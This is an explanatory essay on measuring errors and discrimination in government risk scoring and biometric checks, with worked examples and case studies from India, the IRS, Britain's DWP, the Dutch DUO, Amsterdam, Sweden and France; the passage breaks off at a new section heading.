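The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar measured how such checks affect people's benefits. For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), they worked with the government of Jharkhand to randomise the order in which sub-districts began to require biometric authentication for food rations. The experiment covered an area with about 15 million beneficiaries. Because the order was random, differences between the early and late sub-districts can be attributed to the new requirement.

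The requirement did not reduce leakage, the share of the grain that never reached beneficiaries. A fingerprint proves that a customer came to the shop, but not that the shopkeeper handed over the full amount. The average beneficiary spent slightly more time and money collecting rations. For people who had not previously registered an ID with the programme, benefits fell by 10 per cent. If such people made up a quarter of beneficiaries and nobody else lost anything, the average loss would be only 2.5 per cent, which could easily go unnoticed in a survey.

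This loss came partly from paperwork, so a laboratory test of the fingerprint algorithm would not have detected it. Someone whose ID is not linked to a ration card can be refused no matter how well the scanner reads their fingerprint. An audit that covers only people who reach the scanner and have a record to match will miss such cases.

The state later used the authenticated transactions to work out how much grain shops should still have in stock, and reduced new deliveries accordingly. Leakage then fell sharply, but so did the benefits that people received. Shopkeepers who had already sold the missing grain had less to hand out, and passed part of the shortage on to their customers. This change was not randomised, so other events in the same months may have contributed. The result is still good evidence that a measure against corruption can leave the people it is supposed to protect with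 less food.

*Building State Capacity* (2016) reports much better results from the same economists' earlier experiment in Andhra Pradesh. They randomised the rollout of biometric payment cards for a rural employment scheme and for pensions across 157 sub-districts with 19 million people. Payments in the employment scheme became faster and more predictable, and leakage fell in both programmes. The cards did not reduce access to benefits, and most beneficiaries preferred the new system.

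One likely reason for the difference is that Andhra Pradesh continued to pay people who didn't have a card or couldn't authenticate. In terms of the harm product, the state caught many of the errors before anyone lost a payment. The comparison can't prove that this policy explains the difference, because one programme delivered cash and the other delivered grain through shops. But it does show that biometric checks need not exclude people, and an agency that introduces them without an alternative takes an avoidable risk.

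### From fingerprints to faces

Indian agencies also increasingly use face authentication, and Aadhaar's operator had counted 2 billion such transactions by August 2025. A face check can help a labourer with worn fingertips or a pensioner who would otherwise have to travel to an office. But it may fail for other people. Aadhaar enrolment began in 2010, and a face changes more than a fingerprint over the years, especially if the first photograph was taken in childhood.

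Since July 2025, the Ministry of Women and Child Development has required face authentication for the take-home rations it provides to pregnant women, new mothers and young children. Workers at village childcare centres do the checks with a phone app, and have complained of inadequate phones, weak connections and outdated Aadhaar details. These complaints show that the checks cause difficulties, but not how often an eligible woman goes home without food or which women are most at risk.

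The ministry could find out by introducing the requirement in randomly chosen centres first, as Jharkhand did with fingerprints, and visiting eligible families at home to ask what they received. The survey should include women who never came to the centre, because some may have stopped trying after an earlier refusal. In the meantime, workers should be able to hand over the ration after a failed check and record the reason. Some rations might then go to ineligible people. The ministry would lose a month's supplementary food with each such mistake, but an eligible child who is refused loses the same food and has less chance of replacing it.

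## Judging errors when only flagged people are checked

A laboratory that tests face recognition knows which photographs show the same person, so it can count every error, including the people the software missed. An office that scores benefit claims, tax returns or visa applications usually learns the truth only about the cases it chose to check, and the officials who check them may be biased. Whether someone broke the rules is also sometimes a matter of judgement. For example, a tax credit in the United States can depend on whose home a child lived in for more than half the year, and separated parents may honestly disagree about that.

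### What an agency learns from its own checks

Researchers use the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the truth about a case. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where courts use risk scores to predict whether defendants would miss their trial or commit another crime if released. Nobody can observe this for defendants who stay in jail. Doctors know the problem as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients get the definitive examination.

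The type of decision determines which errors stay hidden. A fraud office investigates the people it flags, so it can count false positives but not misses. A visa office can count the visitors who overstayed, but not the refused applicants who would have gone home on time. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes the same problem for lenders, who see whether a customer repays only if they make the loan.

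The table shows a hypothetical benefits office that scores 10,000 people in each of two groups and investigates everyone it flags.

| | Group A | Group B | Does the office know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Flagged and committing fraud | 100 | 200 | Yes, if its checks are accurate |
| Flagged but honest | 400 | 800 | Yes, if its checks are accurate |
| Not flagged but committing fraud | 100 | 200 | No |
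| Base rate of fraud | 2% | 4% | No |

The office doesn't know how many of the 9,500 people in group A it didn't flag committed fraud. If none did, its false positive rate (the share of honest people it flagged) was 4.0 per cent, and it caught all the fraud. If 500 did, its false positive rate was 4.3 per cent, and it caught only 17 per cent of the fraud. When an offence is rare, an agency can therefore estimate its false positive rate from its own checks, but it needs other evidence to estimate how much it misses.

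The uncertainty is just as large at national scale. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026), from the US Congress's auditors, used simulations to estimate that the federal government loses between $116 billion and $304 billion to tax fraud each year.

### When the recorded answer is wrong

Label bias is a systematic error in the recorded answers. One example comes from the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and its audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS does most of these audits by letter. If a taxpayer doesn't reply, it generally disallows the claim and records that the audit led to a change, just as it would after finding a false claim. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) reports that, according to IRS research, Black taxpayers are less likely to reply.

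Suppose half of the audited claims in each of two groups are wrong, whether or not the taxpayer replies. If 20 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second don't reply, and the IRS records a change whenever that happens, it will record changes in 60 per cent of the first group's audits and 70 per cent of the second's, making the second group look less honest. GAO warns that the IRS plans new audits partly from past results, so it could end up selecting the kinds of returns whose filers tend not to answer letters.

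GAO recommended that the IRS also calculate its results without the audits that taxpayers did not answer. Excluding them removes honest people from the count of false claims, but it also removes dishonest people. The IRS could get a better estimate by phoning or visiting a random sample of the people who did not reply.

Where an offence depends on judgement, two officials could decide the same files without seeing the risk score or each other's decision. If they disagree about a fifth of the files, an auditor can't treat either verdict as ground truth. Agreement would be more reassuring, though two officials can share the same prejudice.

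### Checking people the system did not flag

Random checks of unflagged cases are the most direct way to measure how many cases a system misses. Suppose the office in the example checks 500 of the 9,500 unflagged people in group A at random and finds 5 cases of fraud. This suggests that the system missed about 95 cases in all and caught roughly half of the fraud. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share caught runs from about 31 to 71 per cent. In a larger programme with the same rates, the office would need about 9,000 random checks in each group to estimate that share to within about 5 percentage points.

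An agency can learn more from each check by sampling most heavily just below the threshold, where fraud is probably more common, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It should also keep paying people during a random check, since it has no reason to suspect them. A visa office would find random checks harder to justify, because it could identify wrong refusals only by admitting some people it would normally refuse. It could limit the experiment to borderline applicants, but it would then learn nothing about errors among the applicants it considers riskiest.

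Without random checks, an auditor can still calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the known facts. Based on those facts alone, the share of fraud caught in group A could be anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent. If the auditor assumes that fraud is no more common among unflagged people than among flagged ones, the lower bound rises only to 5 per cent. Assuming that no more than 2 per cent of unflagged people commit fraud raises it to 34 per cent. To get useful bounds, the auditor has to make an assumption like this one, which someone could reasonably dispute.

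*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives bounds of this kind for accuracy and fairness, and obtains exact answers under two further assumptions. The first is that, among people with the same recorded details, the decision to check someone was unrelated to whether they were guilty. This fails if an official acted on an unrecorded suspicion. The second is that every kind of person had some chance of being checked, which fails under a strict threshold because the agency checks nobody below it.

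Comparing lenient and strict officials can provide some of the missing information about people who were not flagged. Suppose an office assigns claims to officials at random. For every 1,000 claims, a lenient official investigates 50 and finds 20 frauds, while a strict one investigates 200 and finds 26. If the strict official investigates everyone the lenient one would, the extra 150 checks uncovered 6 frauds, a rate of 4 per cent among people the lenient official would not have investigated. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea, but calls the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong. The comparison also gives no information about people whom no official would investigate.

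### Comparing how often checks succeed

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how often checks succeed in each group and needs no information about unchecked people. If searches of one group's cars find drugs less often, the police may be searching that group on weaker evidence. The main alternative, a benchmark test, compares how often officials check people from different groups who have similar records. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) explains that Becker's test was meant to avoid the benchmark test's main weakness, which is that officials may have known something relevant that the records leave out.

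The outcome test can also mislead, because a group's success rate is an average over people with different risks. Suppose an office checks everyone with at least a 10 per cent risk of fraud. In one group, half of the people it checks have a 12 per cent risk and half have a 60 per cent risk, so 36 per cent of checks succeed. In the other group, nine-tenths have a 12 per cent risk and one-tenth have a 60 per cent risk, so about 17 per cent succeed. The outcome test would suggest discrimination against the second group, although the office applied the same rule to everyone.

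Average success rates can also hide discrimination. If the office checks people from one group once their risk reaches 12 per cent and people from another once it reaches 6 per cent, the second group faces a harsher rule. But the success rate could still be 20 per cent in both groups. This would happen if half of those checked in the first group had a 12 per cent risk and half had a 28 per cent risk, while half of those checked in the second had a 6 per cent risk and half had a 34 per cent risk.

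In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) showed that this problem arises in practice and that the simple outcome test could give misleading results. They analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina with a "threshold test", which estimates each group's distribution of risk and the level of risk at which officers decide to search. Their method has to assume a general shape for the distributions because nobody can observe them directly.

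Auditing an automated system is easier than auditing police officers in one respect, because the system records each person's score. The auditor can compare the success rates of checks on people just above the threshold, whose risks vary less, so averaging distorts the result less. This leaves fewer cases to compare, and label bias can still ruin the comparison. In the example of unanswered letters, the group that replied less often had the higher recorded success rate, so an outcome test would suggest that the IRS was treating that group leniently.

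### Tax audits of Black Americans

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of these problems in a government system. The team, which included economists at the IRS and the Treasury, examined about 148 million US tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so the team used each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they were Black.

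They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The lower figure corresponds to audit rates of 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for others. Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits its claimants more than most other taxpayers, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap in the team's preferred calculation. Around 70 per cent came from a difference in audit rates among EITC claimants, where Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as others.

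The selection of EITC returns is largely automated and doesn't use race, so officials probably weren't deliberately singling out Black claimants. The gap could have reflected differences in how much tax people underreported. Ordinary audits couldn't settle this, because the IRS had chosen whom to audit. But the agency also audits a random sample of taxpayers each year, checking their returns almost line by line. Elzayn and colleagues pooled nearly 72,000 of these random audits from 2010 to 2014 and found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

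The researchers also used the random audits to test other ways of choosing returns. They treated the randomly audited EITC claimants as the whole population and simulated which of them each method would select. The table gives the results when each method audits 1.45 per cent of claimants, the actual rate in 2014. The methods based on true amounts would be impossible in practice, because nobody knows those amounts before an audit, but they show what perfect prediction would do.

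| Returns chosen by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IRS in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | Not simulated |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

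Changing what the system predicts reverses the racial gap in who is selected for audit. The main IRS programme for selecting EITC returns targeted credits that people were not entitled to claim. Many of these errors concern which adult may claim a child, and they are more common on Black taxpayers' returns. One likely reason is that unmarried people can't claim a partner's child, even if they help to support the child. The largest amounts of unpaid tax come from people who hide enough business income to appear eligible for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black.

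Prediction errors widened the gap. It would have been 1.1 percentage points if overclaimed credits were known perfectly, but it was 1.8 points with predictions and 2.0 in reality. In the simulated predictions, Black claimants had more false positives and fewer misses than other claimants. Poor records may be one cause, because the IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a child is related to the taxpayer. The father's details were missing for 54 per cent of children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 37 per cent for other claimants. The IRS keeps its real model confidential, so the study couldn't establish how much each cause contributed to actual audits.

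Which taxpayers are flagged can depend on whether an algorithm predicts the existence or the size of an error, as well as on the subject of the prediction. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), the IRS has historically used an algorithm that predicts whether a taxpayer misreported. Such an algorithm can rank a small, certain error above a large, probable one. However, Elzayn and colleagues found that switching between the two types of prediction had no consistent effect on racial disparities.

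Aiming for total unpaid tax seems both fairer and more lucrative, but the audits are more expensive. An EITC audit costs the IRS about $370 if the return has substantial business income and $23 if it doesn't. Switching targets would raise the share of audited returns with such income from 3 to 93 per cent, and the average cost of an audit about tenfold. The extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost. But with a fixed budget, the IRS could do only about a tenth as many audits, and at the averages in the table it would find about a sixth as much underreporting. It would do somewhat better by auditing only the returns with the highest predictions. The case for the new target is therefore strong if Congress pays for more examiners, and weaker otherwise.

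### What the IRS did next

The IRS accepted the main finding. In May 2023, Commissioner Daniel Werfel sent the Senate the agency's initial findings and warned that they would evolve. The IRS (2023) wrote again that September, saying its own work had confirmed the study's general results. It promised substantially fewer audits of the EITC and similar credits, and said it had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live.

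New EITC audits then fell by 53 per cent, from 183,607 in the 2023 fiscal year to 86,521 in 2024, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA). The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and planned two machine-learning pilots, one to replace the existing rules for selecting EITC returns and the other to look for false business expenses. The Treasury Department's *Update to the Technical Progress Report to TACRE* (2024) adds that researchers had extended the analysis to Hispanic and Asian American taxpayers and that the IRS had filled in some of the missing parental records.

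Cutting audits reduces the number of people affected but doesn't make the selection fairer. If the cut had reduced both rates in the table by the same proportion, Black claimants' audit rate would have fallen from 3.00 to 1.41 per cent and other claimants' from 1.04 to 0.49 per cent. The gap in percentage points would have roughly halved, but Black claimants would still have been nearly three times as likely to face an audit. The IRS had to measure that ratio to find out whether the new model changed it. In May 2025, TIGTA found that the agency had no results yet and had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity.

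In January 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal diversity programmes. The order halted IRS studies of how the tax system affects Black, Asian and Hispanic households, according to the Tax Policy Center's *The Price Of Trump’s Threats To IRS Data*. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025) reports that the Treasury also put its Equity Hub staff on leave. The IRS still agreed later to TIGTA's recommendation to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year, in a way "consistent with law and regulation". But it lost thousands of auditors and other staff in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Those losses make a switch to more expensive audits less likely.

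### Measuring gaps without records of ethnicity

An agency that doesn't record ethnicity can estimate it statistically. Elzayn and colleagues used a method based on Bayes' rule:

P(Black | first name, surname, place) ∝ P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(place | Black) × P(Black).

They calculated the same product for people who are not Black, then scaled the two results to add up to 1. The data on names came from mortgage applications and the census, and "place" was a census area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. The formula assumes that names and place are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not strictly true. So the team compared its estimates with the race that about 2.5 million taxpayers had given when they registered to vote in North Carolina, and found them reasonably accurate.

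Even accurate probabilities can give a biased estimate of a gap. Take two equally large neighbourhoods, one 80 per cent Black and the other 20 per cent. In the second, the tax agency audits 3 per cent of Black residents and 1 per cent of the others. In the first, it audits both groups at rates 0.3 percentage points higher. The true gap across the two neighbourhoods is 2.18 points. An auditor who knows only where people live could estimate it in two ways:

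- *Weighting.* The auditor counts each resident of the first neighbourhood as 80 per cent Black and 20 per cent not, and does the reverse in the second. This mixes the groups together and gives a gap of only 0.90 points.
- *Regression.* The auditor draws a line through the two neighbourhoods' overall audit rates, 2.9 and 1.4 per cent, and extends it to places where nobody or everybody is Black. This gives a gap of 2.50 points, because it attributes the effect of living in the first neighbourhood to race.

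Elzayn and colleagues proved that the true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold. The weighting estimate is too low if the agency audits Black people more than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The regression estimate is too high if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits. Both conditions held in the North Carolina data for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants, so the study reports ranges such as 2.9 to 4.7. The team could not confirm the second condition for taxpayers who didn't claim the credit. Without any such conditions, the range would have been too wide to show even which group faced more audits.

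*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) applies another statistical method to IRS data to study who benefits from the tax deduction for mortgage interest. Such methods work only where names and addresses reveal enough about ethnicity. Surnames reveal less in Britain, for example, where many people of Caribbean descent have the same surnames as their white neighbours. An agency should use the estimates only for averages, because many people with a 70 per cent probability of belonging to an ethnic group will not belong to it.

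A statistics office can avoid guessing people's ethnicity by linking the agency's records to data it already holds. The IRS's *Executive Order 13985* (2024) describes one such project, in which the IRS sent records on more than 436 million individuals to the Census Bureau. The bureau was to match them to its own data on race and return results that protected people's identities. The IRS planned to present preliminary findings on 31 January 2025, eleven days after the president's order of 20 January.

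Linkage keeps individual ethnicity data away from the officials who select cases, but it can leave out people whose records don't match. Elzayn and colleagues could match only 47 per cent of North Carolina's taxpayers to voter records. If people who move often are harder to match and more likely to face an audit, the linked data will understate audit rates, perhaps more for one group than another. The statistics office should therefore publish match rates for checked and unchecked people.

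An agency could also ask people their ethnicity directly. Daniel Ho, one of the study's authors, told Bloomberg Government that response rates had plummeted at some agencies that made the question voluntary (*IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts*). A low response rate distorts the results most if it depends on both ethnicity and the agency's decision. Suppose a minority makes up 30 per cent of the people an agency checks and 12 per cent of everyone else, so its members are about three times as likely to be checked when checks are rare. If minority members who have been checked are half as likely to answer as everyone else, they will appear in a survey to be only about 1.6 times as likely to be checked. An independent body that asks people before the agency makes its decision should get more reliable answers.

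### Why fairness measures conflict

Even an agency with perfect information may be unable to satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness. The benefits office in the first example catches half of the fraud in both groups, and one flag in five is correct in both, so it treats the groups equally by these two measures. But an honest person in group B is about twice as likely to face an investigation, because the office flags 800 of that group's 9,600 honest people (8.3 per cent), compared with 400 of 9,800 in group A (4.1 per cent).

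The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this follows from arithmetic:

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − share of flags that are correct) / share of flags that are correct] × share of fraud caught.

If two groups have different rates of fraud, but the same share of flags is correct in each group and the same share of fraud is caught, their false positive rates must differ, except in trivial cases such as a system whose flags are always correct.

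Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), for scores that express a probability. They considered three requirements. Among people with a score of 30 per cent, 30 per cent should be guilty in each group, and likewise for every other score. Innocent people should have the same average score, x, in both groups, and guilty people should have the same average score, y. The first requirement means that a group's scores add up to its number of guilty people. For a group with base rate p, it follows that

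x(1 − p) + yp = p, or x(1 − p) = (1 − y)p.

Two groups with different base rates can both satisfy this equation only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means the system predicts perfectly.

An agency therefore has to choose between equal false positive rates and flags that are equally likely to be correct. To flag only 4.1 per cent of honest people in group B while still catching half of its fraud, the office would need about a third of its flags there to be correct, compared with a fifth in group A. This would protect honest people in both groups equally, but the office would require stronger evidence before investigating someone from group B. Better predictions reduce this conflict but don't remove it. If four flags in five were correct in both groups, the false positive rates would be 0.3 per cent in group A and 0.5 per cent in group B, and the difference would affect far fewer honest people.

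An agency should measure base rates properly before it uses the theorems to excuse unequal error rates. If two groups commit fraud equally often and the agency checks twice as many randomly chosen people in one of them, it will find twice as much fraud there. It could then cite those records as proof that the group's higher false positive rate was unavoidable. The agency could detect this mistake by checking people at random, at a known rate in each group and with equal care.

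Laboratory tests of biometrics avoid the conflict because they measure the two kinds of error in separate mated and non-mated searches, and the tester decides how many of each to run. The base rate therefore does not affect the true positive identification rate (TPIR) or the false positive identification rate (FPIR), and it is mathematically possible for a system to have equal rates for all groups.

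The same conflict arises when police ask what share of live alerts are correct. Suppose a camera scans 10,000 people from each of two groups, with a TPIR of 90 per cent and an FPIR of 1 in 1,000 for both. If 5 people in the first group and 20 in the second are on the watchlist, the system will produce about 10 false alerts in each group, but 4 or 5 correct alerts in the first and 18 in the second. About 31 per cent of alerts will be correct in the first group and 64 per cent in the second, even though the software's error rates are the same for both.

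## Audits of welfare, student grant and visa systems

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) lends money to people who have claimed Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, and are waiting for their first payment. A machine-learning model scores each request for one of these advances, and staff review the highest-scoring requests before the department pays. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) is DWP's own audit of the model for the year to March 2025. It compares groups of claimants and uses random checks of requests that the model did not flag. Few of the systems described so far have had such checks.

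### How often the British model flags honest people

The staff who review requests don't see the risk score or know that the model made the referral. Their queue also includes randomly chosen low-risk requests. They therefore can't defer to the software the way someone reviewing a face match can.

For each group, the audit measures the share of requests that the model refers to staff and the share of those referred requests that staff reject as fraudulent. DWP counts a referral as correct if staff reject the request as fraudulent. It divides each group's rates by those of a comparison group and publishes only the ratios.

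These ratios don't directly show how often honest people face a review. Let R be the ratio of referral rates, C the ratio of the shares that are correct, and q the share that is correct in the comparison group. The ratio of wrong referrals per request is then

R × (1 − Cq) / (1 − q).

DWP has not published q, so the table gives the result for two possible values.

| Group | Comparison group | Referrals (R) | Share correct (C) | Wrong referrals if q is 10% | Wrong referrals if q is 50% |
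|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 53 | 87 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
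| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The model works worst for older claimants. It refers people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but its referrals of the older group are correct much less often. DWP acknowledges that the model works less well than expected for these age groups.

DWP treats it as a good sign when a group's two ratios are both above 1 or both below 1. This is a weak test, because couples pass it even though their referrals are correct only about a quarter as often as those of single people. If more than about 21 per cent of single people's referrals were correct, couples would face more wrong referrals than single people.

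Non-UK nationals have the opposite problem. Their referrals are correct about as often as those of UK nationals, so the outcome test shows no sign of a harsher standard for them. But honest non-UK claimants are still more than twice as likely as honest UK claimants to face a review. The conflict between fairness measures described earlier therefore occurs in a working government system.

DWP urges caution about the result for people aged 66 and over because they made only 0.1 per cent of the requests. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says the model scores almost a million requests a year, so this group would include roughly 1,000 people. That is enough to be confident that their referral rate is far higher, even if the exact ratio is uncertain.

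### What the random checks add

The same ratio puts an upper limit on the referral rate, which DWP keeps secret. No group's rate can exceed 100 per cent, so the rate for the comparison group, people aged 35 to 44, can't be much above 2 per cent, a forty-ninth of that maximum. The rate for everyone can't be much above 6 per cent, because no other age group has more than 2.8 times the comparison group's rate.

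DWP also reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. It made that sample by combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If this meant half of each, the result would be impossible. With a fraud rate of h among high-risk requests and l among low-risk ones, the ratio would be

h / [(h + l) / 2] = 2h / (h + l),

which can't exceed 2. DWP must therefore have taken the same fraction of each kind, or weighted the results to represent all requests.

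On that reading, the share of fraudulent requests that the model catches is 2.9 times the share of all requests that it refers. It refers at most about 6 per cent of requests, so it catches at most about 17 per cent of the fraudulent ones. If it refers 2 per cent of requests, it catches about 6 per cent of the fraudulent ones.

DWP told MPs that staff rejected about 7,000 requests in three years after the model flagged them, which saved less than £5 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). This is about 2,300 rejections a year. As a rough check, if the model scored a million requests a year and referred 20,000, about 12 per cent of its referrals would have been correct, and staff would have approved the other 17,700. At that rate, couples would face slightly fewer wrong referrals than single people.

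DWP argues that its wider controls have prevented much more fraud indirectly, and that without the model it would have to ask every claimant for evidence. Before the controls, everyone had to attend an in-person appointment, which was a much larger burden than a review of 2 per cent of requests. But those benefits don't require large gaps between groups, and the department hasn't published what the model costs.

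For honest people whom staff approve after a referral, the median delay is one day. The median doesn't show how long the slowest reviews take, which matters to someone who has asked for an advance to buy food. The audit also treats every rejection as correct, so if staff wrongly reject an honest person who can't produce a document, that mistake makes the model look more accurate.

### The groups that DWP could not test

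The 2025 audit has no results by ethnicity, sex or disability. DWP asks claimants optional equality questions, but fewer than 70 per cent of the people the model referred gave usable answers, and the department does not analyse the data when the response rate is below that level. Amnesty International, in evidence that Trendall quotes, says DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The response rate is a good reason to distrust a simple comparison, but the British government could still look for disparities by linking the records to census data, as US officials planned to do for tax audits.

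DWP also says that nationality is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act 2010. The Act does not list nationality separately, but its definition of race, which is a protected characteristic, includes nationality. The gap for foreign nationals is therefore relevant to discrimination law.

IMA (2026), the independent authority that monitors EU citizens' rights in Britain, saw classified information and was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Other details of a claim can still differ between nationalities and produce the ratio of 2.27 in the model's output.

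It is also hard to tell whether the gaps have changed. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes a February 2024 internal analysis that found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. In the 2025 audit, DWP replaced disability with reported illness and marital status with couple claims, and warned that neither is a reliable substitute. DWP may have been justified in changing the definitions, but it should have repeated the old analysis alongside the new one.

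DWP promised to retrain the model and measure the gaps again. In July 2026 it wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about the model's effectiveness (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). That October, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of the referrals were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The minister answered that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of these figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The answer is consistent with how the advances model works, since it refers requests to staff for review.

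The question will soon affect more people. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that DWP is testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. A mistaken choice could disrupt a household's regular income rather than delay a single loan.

### Home visits to Dutch students

A risk score can create similar gaps without machine learning. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a simple set of rules to help choose which students to visit at home. Students who lived away from their parents received a larger grant, and inspectors checked whether they lived at the address they had given.

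The rules gave each student a score from 0 to 180. Younger students, those in vocational education and those who lived close to their parents scored higher, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024). DUO did not use ethnicity, but it had no proper justification for some of the higher scores and never evaluated how well the rules worked.

In *DUO CUB*, Algorithm Audit, a European organisation that tests algorithms for bias, dates the first warning to June 2023, when journalists reported that more than 95 per cent of students appealing against DUO's decisions had a migration background. This figure can't show an error rate, because it depends on who was visited, who was penalised and who appealed, but it was extreme enough to justify an investigation.

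Early evidence relied on surnames. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, then supplied totals by country of birth and parents' country of birth for five years between 2014 and 2022, so DUO never had to learn any individual student's background. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) used these totals to check a method that works without ethnic data. The method groups students with similar recorded details into clusters and looks for clusters that the algorithm treats unusually harshly. In a test covering more than 250,000 students, it detected the known disparity for those with a non-European migration background. An agency without ethnic data could use the method as an early warning, but would still need outside data to learn the backgrounds of the people in a cluster.

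Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that even among students to whom the algorithm gave low risk scores, those of non-European descent received more visits than others. Staff made the final selection by hand, so a fairer score would not have removed the whole gap.

An auditor can separate the effect of risk scores from the effect of staff decisions, as in this invented example. Suppose 10 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B get a high score. Staff visit 10 per cent of the high scorers and 1 per cent of the low scorers in group A, but 15 and 2 per cent in group B. Overall, they visit 1.9 per cent of group A and 4.6 per cent of group B, a ratio of 2.4. If staff had visited high and low scorers in group B at the same rates as in group A, they would have visited 2.8 per cent of group B, and the ratio would have been 1.5. The rest of the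 gap comes from staff visiting group B more often at the same score level. Algorithm Audit examined DUO's process in this way, from the risk profile and manual selection to findings of unlawful use and objections.

The Dutch government responded more decisively than the British one. Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm* reports that the education minister suspended the algorithm and ordered that only a random sample of students be checked. After the investigations, the government apologised for indirect discrimination, according to the magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

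Random selection gives every student the same chance of a visit, but most visits find nothing. DWP reports that its model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection. If a good risk score for students did as well, random visits would find about a third as many cases as the same number of visits chosen by the score.

### Amsterdam, Sweden and France

Amsterdam tried to remove bias before launch. Its Smart Check model picked out welfare applications for closer investigation. An early version wrongly flagged people with migrant backgrounds more often, so the developers reweighted the training data until the gap shrank. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often and did no better overall than caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

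With so few applications, chance may explain some of this reversal. But the city had decided in advance that it could end the project based on the pilot's results, and it did. If it had relied on the corrected results from old data, it would have launched a model with a gap nobody expected.

In Sweden, the social insurance agency used a model to score claims for a benefit that pays parents who stay at home with a sick child. In 2024, journalists at Lighthouse Reports and *Svenska Dagbladet* analysed 2017 data on about 6,000 people the agency had investigated, some of whom it had picked at random. The model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without a degree more often than others. The journalists could calculate these errors only because an inspectorate had kept the data. The agency said its system complied with Swedish law and refused to disclose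 how it worked.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, obtained the code for old versions of the scoring formula used by the family benefits agency, CNAF, and calculated scores for typical households. Low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised the score. This is strong evidence about whom the formula targeted, but the campaigners had no data on outcomes, so they couldn't measure how often it was wrong about those people. A group of organisations challenged the system before France's highest administrative court in 2024.

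### When the rule is wrong for everyone

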